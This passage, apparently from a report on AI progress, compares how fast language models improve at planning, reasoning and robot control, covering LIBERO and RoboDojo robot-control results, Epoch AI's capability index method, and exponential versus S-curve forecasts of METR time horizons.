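4. The software adds new images to the record of all earlier rounds, and the model takes its next turn.

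Each model attempted 2,000 LIBERO trials:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 49.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | maximum | 80.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | 48.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | maximum | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before robot training | very high | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after training on LIBERO | very high | 74.4% |

Qwen3.8-27B is an open model with 27 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and training strengthens whatever led to success. They trained it only in simulators, without demonstrations.

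The model makes eight attempts at the same task from the same starting position. An attempt scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The training program gives attempt i the weight

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where Rᵢ is its score, and the mean and standard deviation come from all eight scores. If two attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25. Each success is then 0.75 above the mean and each failure 0.25 below it, so a success counts three times as much as a failure. Training makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely, including its reasoning, and everything in the failed ones less likely.

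If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This is a serious problem early in training. With a 2% success rate and independent attempts, only about 15% of groups of eight contain a success. On LIBERO-Long, the untrained model succeeded in 0.4% of trials, which would leave about 3% of groups usable.

Tang and colleagues therefore began with the other three suites. By the time they added LIBERO-Long, the model's success rate on it had already risen to 39.0% without any practice on that suite. This is good evidence that the model had learned something more general than the movements for particular tasks. At a 39.0% success rate, about 98% of groups contain both successes and failures. Further training raised the rate to 53.2%. The whole training run used a lot of computing, about 50,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor.

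### Familiar tasks, changed tasks and a real robot

As the LIBERO-Pro results showed, π0.5 copes well with familiar movements but not with new ones. The trained Qwen model scores lower on the original LIBERO but holds up much better when the task changes:

| Test | π0.5 | Trained Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Reworded instruction | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Restyled objects | 96.0% | 60.2% |
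| Swapped object positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

Both models learned from the same 40 tasks. The π0.5 figures come from other studies, but the gaps in the last two rows are far too large for small differences in testing to explain. The Qwen model averages 62.1% across the four changed tests, compared with 53.3% for π0.5. These averages depend on the mix of tests, and π0.5 would be ahead if there were two more tests of restyled objects.

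The reasoning model lost 36.5 points when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, a change that also sharply lowered the score of the VLA ABot-M0.

Tang and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on two more tasks in the simulated part of RoboDojo and had it control a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled before. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials (60%), picking up an object in 12 of 20 attempts and pushing blocks into a line in 6 of 10. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from 41% to 77%. The untrained model failed every time and the version trained only on LIBERO succeeded 7 times, so simulated practice did improve the model's control of the real robot.

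In six of the 12 failures, the model used up the 25 rounds allowed per trial. In the other six, it left the blocks crooked three times, knocked an object over twice and let a tennis ball roll away once.

The model is still slow. It writes about 3,200 tokens of reasoning before each move, which takes 4.3 seconds on a top data-centre processor and would take about 15 seconds on a high-end gaming card. Reaching these speeds also requires compressing the model, which makes it less accurate. The success rates were measured on the uncompressed version, so they don't show how well the compressed one works.

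### Independent results on RoboDojo and RoboLab

LIBERO was the Qwen model's training ground, so other benchmarks are a better guide to general skill. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, ran GPT-6 Astra on all 42 simulated tasks in RoboDojo, with 50 trials each, and compared it with 40 published robot policies. Astra chose hand poses, much as in the LIBERO study, at medium reasoning effort. It came first, with an average of 22.5%. The table compares it with the two policies that ranked next and with GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model:

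| RoboDojo category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA G0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 0% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% | 0.9% |

Astra does best on tasks where the hard part is knowing what to do. It succeeded in 40% of trials on a task that involves solving an equation, which no robot policy ever completed. But it never inserted tubes in a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59% of trials, and it built a tower in 2% of trials, compared with 79% for the best policy. Astra leads overall, but without the open-ended category, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4%.

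Astra also had some help, because the language models received a written description of each task and how the benchmark scores it. Zhang and colleagues didn't rerun the robot policies with the same text.

The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.5 is much cleaner, because both used the same interface, prompts and tasks. The success rate rose from 0.9% to 22.5%, a gain of 3.5 in log-odds. Both models came out in 2026, so the improvement took less than nine months. This is the best evidence that general models are quickly getting better at controlling robots. Not every recent model does as well, though. DeepSeek-Flash, a Chinese model, scored 1.9% in a shorter run with the same interface.

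Changing the interface can have as large an effect as changing the model. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), by a joint research team, reports RoboDojo results for Astra under many different conditions:

| How Astra controlled the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Setting joint angles | 9.7% |
| Setting hand poses | 15.6% |
| Giving a direction and distance for each movement | 18.1% |
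| Reviewing movements proposed by π0.5, four at a time | 25.8% |
| Using notes and code that it had made from demonstrations | 29.7% |
| Combining such notes with reviews of π0.5's proposals | 54.2% |
| Using such notes, with up to ten times the usual number of steps | 81.9% |

The gain from the first row to the last is 3.7 in log-odds, slightly more than the gain from GPT-5.5 to Astra. The combination that scored 54.2% shows that two weak controllers can perform much better together, since π0.5 on its own scored 6.9%. The combination used about 7.5 times as many tokens as setting hand poses alone.

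Astra did worse with demonstrations in one study and better in the other. When Zhang and colleagues showed it a single demonstration from a different arrangement of the same task, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% with images and to 12.9% with a text description. They suggest that Astra may have copied positions that didn't fit the new arrangement. In the joint team's study, Astra examined the available training demonstrations and wrote its own guidance and small programs before the test. Its score nearly doubled, probably because the guidance and programs gave it something to adapt.

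The extra steps helped because Astra could detect when it had missed an object and try again. Performance improved most on the precision tasks. But this works only because the simulation pauses while Astra computes. With the standard number of steps, the robot moved for 8 to 76 seconds per trial, but Astra took an average of 55 minutes to compute what to do.

Physical robots can't always try again after a failure. The joint team's real robots sometimes shut themselves down after hitting a table or overheating. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. Zhang and colleagues stopped their own hardware tests after Astra's movements damaged equipment.

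Thinking time also causes failures when the environment keeps changing while a model reasons. In a simulated kitchen that ran while Astra reasoned, it correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set. By the time the burner was off, about 90 seconds later, the egg had charred.

RoboLab, a simulated benchmark from NVIDIA, has 120 tasks with objects on a table. It is designed for policies trained elsewhere, because a policy trained and tested in the same simulator may just memorize how things look there. The comparison policies on its leaderboard were trained on recordings of real robots, and the Qwen model was trained in other simulators.

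| Policy | All 120 tasks | 17 complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 36.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | 37.3% | 13.2% |

The trained Qwen model and NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy are effectively tied overall, but NVIDIA's policy succeeds nearly twice as often on the complex tasks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra leads the other systems listed in the paper on RoboLab, though its success is only moderate.

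The Qwen model did much worse on RoboDojo as a whole. It succeeded in 21 of 540 trials, and 15 of those successes came from the two tasks it had practised. In 370 trials, it filled its context, the limited amount of text and images it can take into account. Its training clearly transferred to other short tasks but hasn't yet produced a general robot controller.

### Why 5.5% and 80.6% don't make a trend

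The best model in Anthropic's July study completed 5.5% of LIBERO trials, and the best general model in the November study completed 80.6%, a difference of 4.3 in log-odds. If the two scores were comparable, the odds of success would have doubled about every three weeks between the two publications. On the physical robots of Table30, the odds took between six months and a year to double.

A lot more than the date changed between the two LIBERO scores:

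| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026 |
| Action format | single movement commands for the hand | target poses for the hand |
| Work left to the controller | turning a command into joint movements | inverse kinematics, and moving until the arm reaches the pose or something blocks it |
| Decisions per attempt | often hundreds | about 20 in the Qwen model's training |
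| Prompt | details such as joint count and force limits | also how the robot's axes appear in each camera image |
| Reasoning effort | adaptive, with the model choosing how much to think | maximum |
| Context | earlier turns, filled by many small movements | earlier rounds, each covering a larger movement |

The number of decisions alone could explain a large difference in success rates. Suppose Astra needs 20 rounds for a LIBERO task and each round has the same, independent chance of ruining the attempt. Its 80.6% success rate then implies that 98.9% of rounds go well. With the same reliability per decision, an attempt that took 300 commands would succeed only 4% of the time. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because small movements are easier to get right and models can correct some mistakes.

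The new prompt may also matter, because it tells the model which direction in the image corresponds to which movement of the arm, and similar information helped most in July. Differences in context probably matter less, because only Opus 4.6 got significantly worse when Berman and colleagues removed most of the earlier turns.

The cursor improved Mythos Preview's results by 2.0 in log-odds, and going from medium to maximum effort improved Astra's by 1.5. Together these effects equal about 3.5 of the 4.3 gap, but they come from different models and task sets, so they wouldn't necessarily add up in a single test. Still, tools and settings can evidently account for gaps of this size.

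The models themselves also improved, at least somewhat. The untrained Qwen model scored 1.6% with the November interface, so the interface alone doesn't make a weak controller good. Astra also outscored GPT-5.5 on RoboDojo with the same interface.

For a like-for-like comparison, testers would run Mythos Preview with the November interface and Astra with the July one, using the same prompts, cameras, and limits on steps and context. They would run each model at both low and maximum effort. If Mythos Preview scored 40% with pose commands, for example, the change of set-up would explain more than half of the gap in log-odds. Testers would also need to run older models, such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.5, and plot the scores by release date, because a difference between just two models may have more to do with the companies that made them than with the months between their releases.

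### Does better reasoning produce better control?

Berman and colleagues found that extra reasoning had little effect on most of their results. In the walking tasks, Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 whether it reasoned a lot or not at all. On the toy machines, the newer models did worse with a larger reasoning budget, possibly because they overcomplicated simple problems. In the November study, by contrast, Astra scored 31 points lower at medium effort than at maximum. The trained Qwen model's score fell from 74.4% to 21.9% at low effort, where it wrote about a quarter as much reasoning before each move.

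These findings can be reconciled because the tasks differ. Reasoning can help a model choose a target pose, since it has to estimate where an object is and how to approach it. But a command that moves a joint for a fraction of a second calls for a quick reaction, and Berman and colleagues suspect that long reasoning interferes with this.

Low scores may also have hidden some of the benefit of more reasoning in July. If a model succeeds in 1% of trials and more reasoning improves its log-odds of success as much as it improved Astra's, its success rate rises only to about 4%. In 200 trials, that is 8 successes instead of 2, a difference that is hard to tell from chance. But the same benefit would have raised a success rate of 5.5% to 20%, so low scores can't be the whole explanation.

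The effect of reasoning also depends on the model. Mythos Preview, the strongest model in July, was the clearest exception in the walking tasks, scoring 40.2 at low effort and 54.1 at maximum. GPT-5.4 also benefited significantly from reasoning when it wrote controllers for legged robots. Newer models may be better at using reasoning for physical tasks. The Qwen model's large drop is weaker evidence, because it was trained only at very high effort and had not learned to work with less reasoning.

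With maximum effort, Astra's success rate rose from 26.0% to 82.6% on LIBERO's Spatial suite, where object positions vary, but only from 67.0% to 82.2% on the Object suite. Judging by this difference, Astra probably uses much of the extra reasoning to work out positions.

Strong written reasoning doesn't by itself enable a model to control a robot. Before its robot training, the Qwen model scored 98.3% on AIME 2026, a difficult mathematics contest, and 89.6% on GPQA Diamond, but it completed only 1.6% of LIBERO trials. Training raised its LIBERO score to 74.4%, while its average on nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision stayed almost the same.

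Reasoning seems to help once a model has learned to apply it to a robot. Tang and colleagues suggest that Astra's head start may come from its training in computer use and its strong spatial reasoning, but no experiment has yet separated their effects. Strong reasoning has so far given little advantage in tasks that require precise contact. In RoboDojo's precision tasks, Astra succeeded about a fifth as often as GalaxeaVLA G0.5, which learned from demonstrations.

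## Putting the three abilities on one scale

Ho and colleagues designed their "Rosetta Stone" method to convert scores from different benchmarks into one unit. It could in principle cover planning, reasoning and robot control, as long as some models have taken tests of all three.

### Joining benchmarks through shared models

The method uses the S-curve formula from the first section, with a capability, C_m, for every model m, and a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b, for every benchmark b:

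score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula matched the scores as closely as possible.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks, on the scale that Epoch AI uses today. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21:

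| Model's capability | Expected score, WeirdML | Expected score, ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose one model has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 25%, while another has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%. Solving the formula for capability puts the first model at about 140 and the second at about 150. These values are comparable even though the two models share no test, because other models have taken both tests, and their scores determine each test's difficulty and slope.

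Because the slopes differ, the same ten points of capability add 0.8 to the log-odds on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI.

The scores don't determine the unit or the zero point of the scale. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would predict the same scores. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language questions, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the yearly growth of 0.55 units (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) is about equal to the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65).

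To make the unit easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared models' capability scores with their METR time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. By their formula, a year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months, although they give five months in the main text.

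### What the Epoch Capabilities Index contains

Epoch AI applies the method to new results in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 on the index and GPT-5 at 150. If the 130 refers to the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original 0.55 units a year equals about 13 index points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

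When the index began, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The agreement with METR's own trend was good evidence in 2025, because the index's original 38 benchmarks didn't include METR's tasks. The current index uses METR's horizons as an input, so the two are no longer independent.

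Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, with index values for 264 models. They can be grouped roughly as follows:

| Kind of test | Benchmarks in the index |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 and Tier 4 (old and corrected versions of both), MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, GSM8K, ProofBench |
| Programming and machine learning | SWE-bench Verified, MirrorCode, Aider Polyglot, DeepSWE, FrontierCode, GSO, Terminal-Bench 2.0, WeirdML, PostTrainBench, METR Time Horizons |
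| Cybersecurity | Cybench, ExploitBench |
| Computer use and office work | OSWorld, OSWorld 2.0, The Agent Company, APEX-Agents, GDPval, Remote Labor Index, DeepResearchBench |
| Puzzles and games | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, Chess Puzzles, Mystery Game Puzzles, EBR-bench, BALROG |
| Images and shapes | GeoBench, VPCT, CadEval |
| Knowledge, language and common sense | GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA Verified, Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleBench, Fiction.liveBench, Lech Mazur Writing, MMLU, BBH, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, Adversarial NLI, ARC AI2, OpenBookQA, PIQA, ScienceQA, SuperGLUE, TriviaQA, WinoGrande |
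| Others | CL-bench, CL-bench Life, DTBench, LMCA, Surface Evolver Bench |

None of these benchmarks tests PDDL planning or robot control. The games come closest to planning. Chess puzzles require looking several moves ahead, and Epoch AI built EBR-bench around a complex board game, though its purpose is to test whether models learn from experience. The closest to robotics is probably VPCT, in which models predict physical events from pictures but don't act on them. The rate of 14 points a year therefore describes progress in reasoning, knowledge, programming and computer use, and can't establish how fast planning or robot control is improving.

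Epoch AI could add the competition planning tasks fairly easily, since GPT-5 and other general models have taken them. Robot control is harder to add because a VLA such as π0.5 can't take the mathematics and programming tests, so it has no scores linking it to the index. General models that operate robots could supply the link, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 have taken both RoboDojo and written tests. The first estimates would be poor, though. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which nearly every model scores close to zero.

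A forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes the more basic objection that the size of a gap on the index depends on assuming that every benchmark follows the same logistic curve, stretched or shifted. With a different S-shaped curve, the models would keep roughly the same order, but the distances between them would change. Even so, according to the post, the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture.

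Its more troubling example comes from METR's data. If an hour of time horizon always represented the same amount of ability, Claude Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance over Claude Opus 4.5 than all earlier progress combined, because it added 6 hours 39 minutes to a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. The index is nearly straight over years when the horizon curves steeply upward. Neither shape proves that ability is growing steadily or exponentially.

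### Does one ability explain the scores?

The index gives each model a single number, which works well only if models that are better at one kind of task tend to be better at the others. This is mostly true of the written and computer-based tests that Epoch AI covers. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they share and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, although Epoch AI's description swaps these two figures in one place.

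Some of this correlation comes from time. In a primary school, children with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. Similarly, a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, even if the tests measure unrelated abilities. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures. To find out whether planning and robot control share an underlying ability, researchers would need to compare models released at about the same time.

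Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal-component analysis to look for common factors in benchmark scores. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then finds further sums that capture what is left. The first sum, or component, accounted for about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as we would expect if a general ability raised scores on all of them.

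Only one other component stood out from noise, and it barely did. It contrasts office work and computer use with understanding videos, predicting physical events and solving the hardest FrontierMath problems. Claude models did unusually well on office work and computer use for their overall level. Two models with the same index value could differ in these skills, which would matter for a robot because it needs both to act over many steps and to understand what it sees.

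The evidence for a single factor is probably weaker than it looks. Most models had results on only some of the benchmarks, and the analysis filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models, which may make the benchmarks appear more alike than they are. *ADELE technical blog*, which proposes defining abilities in advance, objects that the analysis used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. It also argues that having only one to three abilities is inconsistent with models' very uneven strengths. The first objection is stronger, because models can still have uneven strengths when one factor explains half of the variation.

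A common factor could arise because models have one deep ability that helps with everything, or because developers train them for many unrelated tasks at once. The scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern a small piece of evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

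Robot control is a sharper example. Training in simulators raised the LIBERO score of Tang and colleagues' Qwen model by 5.2 log-odds but hardly changed its average on reasoning, coding and vision tests, so an index built from those tests would have shown almost no progress. On LIBERO at least, this separate training mattered far more than general ability.

Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics and software, but according to its *Domain-specific ECI*, the calculation scales them all to rise at the same overall pace. These versions can show that one family of models is unusually good at mathematics, but not that models are improving faster at mathematics than at software.

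### The cases side by side

No existing index covers all three abilities, so the remaining option is to calculate several measures of progress for each test and see whether they agree. For the planning row, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 tasks, compared with 155 in the first, shorter version of the study.

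| Test and period | Percentage points per year | Log-odds per year | Horizon doubling time | Months from launch to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planning** | | | | |
| Competition tasks, GPT-4.1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10 months | +75 | +4.3 | | not saturated |
| Competition tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 months | +25 | +1.1 | | not saturated |
| PlanBench | | | | about 42 |
| **Reasoning** | | | | |
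| ARC-AGI-2, o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol, 14 months | +77 | +5.1 | | about 16 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | | | | 14 |
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | | | 2 to 6 months | |
| **Robot control** | | | | |
| Table30, separate fine-tuning, π0 to Spirit v1.5, 15 months | +18 | +0.8 | | not saturated |
| Table30, one model for all tasks, π0 to DM0, 16 months | +21 | +1.3 | | not saturated |
| BEHAVIOR | | | | not saturated |
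| LIBERO | | | | about 20 |
| Tesla driving | | | about 20 months | |

The top score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% to 92.5% in 14 months. In log-odds, that is a rise from −3.5 to 2.5, a gain of 6.0, or 5.1 a year. On the competition tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 of 360 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, a log-odds gain of 3.6 in ten months, or 4.3 a year.

The 42 months for PlanBench run from mid-2022 to Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that this model averaged about 97% on four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 without extra planning software did much worse, so not every leading model had saturated the benchmark. The 16 months for ARC-AGI-2 depend on counting 92.5% as close enough to the maximum.

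Most of the empty cells reflect changes in the tests:

- FrontierMath Tier 4 has no yearly rate because Epoch AI corrected and removed problems between the first and last scores.
- BEHAVIOR doubled its number of tasks and shortened its time limit between the two challenges. Ignoring those changes would give 31 points and 1.7 log-odds a year.
- LIBERO's last big gain came from fine-tuning the same model in a better way, and its scores have been flat since then.
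- METR's comparison of time horizons included no formal planning test and reached no result for robot arms.

ARC-AGI-3 is missing because its default prompt changed in June 2026, and the three months after that are too short for a yearly rate.

One can make a rough estimate for FrontierMath by adjusting the old scores for errors in the problems, as Epoch AI does in its index. About 40% of the old Tier 4 problems had errors, so the launch score of 5% becomes about 8%. The rise from 8% to Astra's 97.6% is a gain of 6.1 in log-odds in 14 months, almost the same as on ARC-AGI-2. But Astra failed only one of the 41 scored problems, and the gain would be 5.4 if it had failed two.

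### How the ranking changes

Reasoning is ahead of robot control in all four columns of the table. No other ordering holds throughout, and this one holds in the last column only with recent reasoning tests. ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for about five years, longer than LIBERO took to saturate. But RLBench, released the same year as ARC-AGI-1, was still at 89.4% in the 2026 AI Index. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, and saturation times within a single ability vary at least that much.

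Whether planning or robot control improved faster depends on the measure. Planning gained slightly more percentage points a year than robot control on Table30, even counting only reasoning models. In log-odds, planning gained 1.1 a year, which falls between the two Table30 estimates of 0.8 and 1.3. The robot benchmark LIBERO saturated in less than half the time PlanBench took. If the planning series starts with GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, planning improved almost as fast as ARC-AGI-2 scores.

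Even the large gap in log-odds between ARC-AGI-2 and the competition tasks may reflect little difference in the underlying abilities. If general ability grows by 14 index points a year, a benchmark with WeirdML's slope of 0.08 gains 1.1 log-odds a year, the same as the planning rate. A benchmark with a slope of 0.37 would gain 5.2, about the ARC-AGI-2 rate. The competition tasks probably have a shallow slope because their difficulty varies so much. Nobody has estimated that slope yet, so one general ability growing at one speed could explain both results.

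Testing the same two models on all three abilities removes some of these problems, because the time between the models is then the same for every test. This can be done with GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. MindTopo tested both on planning and reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues tested both on RoboDojo with a fixed interface.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
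|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (MindTopo) | 8.0% | 49.8% | 42 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning (MindTopo) | 18.6% | 59.5% | 41 | 1.9 |
| Robot control (RoboDojo) | 0.9% | 22.5% | 22 | 3.5 |

Robot control improved the least in percentage points but the most in log-odds. The odds of success rose 32-fold on RoboDojo, compared with 11-fold for planning and 6-fold for reasoning. Planning and reasoning gained almost the same number of percentage points, and reasoning gained more than planning in log-odds if the comparison starts from GPT-5.6 Sol, the intermediate model.

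With these results included, the ranking of the three abilities by speed of improvement depends on the measure and the models chosen. Reasoning has improved faster than the specialised robot policies in the first table, but general models have recently improved at robot control at least as fast as at reasoning, measured by log-odds. The rate of improvement seems to depend as much on the kind of system being tested as on the ability.

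### A gap in level and a gap in rate

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) treats robotics as an area of lasting human advantage. It contrasts robots' 12% success rate on household tasks, taken from the AI Index, with science and mathematics tests on which models have overtaken experts. The paper rightly warns that scores on different tests aren't comparable. The 12% is also a single measurement, so it shows how far behind robots were at one moment but can't show whether they are also improving more slowly.

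In mid-2025, METR's horizons for computer use were far shorter than those for software but were doubling about as fast. If that continues, a 50-fold gap stays 50-fold. But if the longer horizon doubles every four months and the shorter one every 20 months, as Tesla's did, the ratio between them doubles every five months, and a 50-fold gap grows to more than 260-fold in a year.

METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of paid work, so large gaps in level should be common even where rates of improvement are similar. These gaps are easier to interpret in horizons than in success rates, because success rates depend on how hard the designers made the test. In May 2025, for example, the best robot policies scored about 97% on LIBERO and the best reasoning model scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, but this didn't mean that robot control was ahead of reasoning.

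## Extending the trends: exponentials, S-curves and past forecasts

An analyst can forecast an ability from its past scores by extending the fitted line beyond the most recent model. This is called *extrapolation*, and it assumes that the measure will keep its meaning, that whatever drove past progress will keep growing at the same pace, and that the trend will not reach a ceiling.

Small differences in the fitted rate become large differences in the forecast. METR's doubling times for software range from 89 to 196 days, depending on which models the trend includes. The table extends each of them from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025:

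| Doubling time | Growth over two years | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | about 300-fold | 1,570 hours, over nine months of full-time work |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 48-fold | 250 hours, about six weeks |
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 13-fold | 70 hours, under two weeks |

Each rate is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure, so even if that trend continues, growth over two years could range from 23-fold to 113-fold.

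A tenfold increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of improvement, depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. It found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than 2-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

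The record horizon crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and about the end of 2024, so the fast growth in those years probably overstates the gain in ability somewhat. The easy stretch can't explain the growth since then, because the horizon was already past it. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, the horizon rose from one hour to twelve, doubling about every 100 days.

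The main driver of past progress is computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that time horizons grow in proportion to the computing power that companies invest in. When they replace the constant growth of the past with OpenAI's projection of its own computing power, a one-month horizon at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

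The delay is so long because, in their model, spending on computing also pays for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving regardless, a slowdown would cause a much shorter delay. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that 46% of horizon growth came from algorithms. By that estimate, even if computing growth stopped completely, the doubling time would only lengthen from 131 days to about 285.

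### METR's exponential and the S-curve

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so in its trend the horizon grows exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau equally well, though they present this as a competing hypothesis rather than a forecast.

An S-curve is hard to rule out because its early part looks exponential. Before rounding, the yearly scores of the steadily growing system in the first section rose by factors of 2.6, 2.5, 2.3, 1.9, 1.5 and 1.2. An exponential fits the first three scores very well, and anyone who saw only those would have used one.

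Ge and colleagues first fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. They report that METR had tried the same kind of curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

The two fits differ partly because they measure errors differently. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. Overestimating GPT-4's 3.5 minutes fourfold adds less to that total than missing GPT-5's 214 minutes by 10%, so the last few models largely determine the curve.

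Later results have contradicted this first curve. An S-curve of this type reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, which here is June 2025. The record was then about two hours, so the curve should level off at around four. Yet METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and that model was released in the month the paper came out. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but that raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55%, far too little to explain the difference.

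Their second model is more plausible. It treats a language model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where *base* stands for everything a model can do without reasoning training, *reasoning* is zero for models that lack such training, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Each technology follows its own S-curve over time. If a new technology takes off just as the old one levels off, the product can look exponential for years. Ge and colleagues also prove that such a product levels off after its last inflection point.

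In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. Under the formula, reasoning can at most double after its inflection point, and the base curve is mostly complete by then, so the horizon should never get much beyond twice its June 2026 level.

The S-curve model has a smaller average error than METR's exponential, but this is weak evidence for an S-curve. The model has more parameters than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues measured the error on the same data they used for fitting. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

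Their best argument doesn't depend on the fit. They say reasoning training was a breakthrough and expect growth to end without another of similar size. On this view, extending METR's line means assuming that breakthroughs will keep coming. A defender of the exponential can reply that breakthroughs have come often enough since 2019 to keep the line straight, so it already reflects their average rate.

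*Think Fast* (Ward and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizons of models answering without writing out their steps were still growing exponentially up to GPT-5.5, doubling every 246 to 387 days depending on the subject. This is evidence against a plateau in base ability, though it doesn't exactly measure what Ge and colleagues call "base", because reasoning training may also improve a model's immediate answers.

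METR's tasks don't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its data can't show what has happened since July 2026. Other benchmarks show no plateau so far. Epoch AI's index was still rising by about 14 points a year in September 2026, and the ARC-AGI-3 record doubled between July and September. Three months is too short to rule out a plateau, but the data give no particular reason to expect one now.

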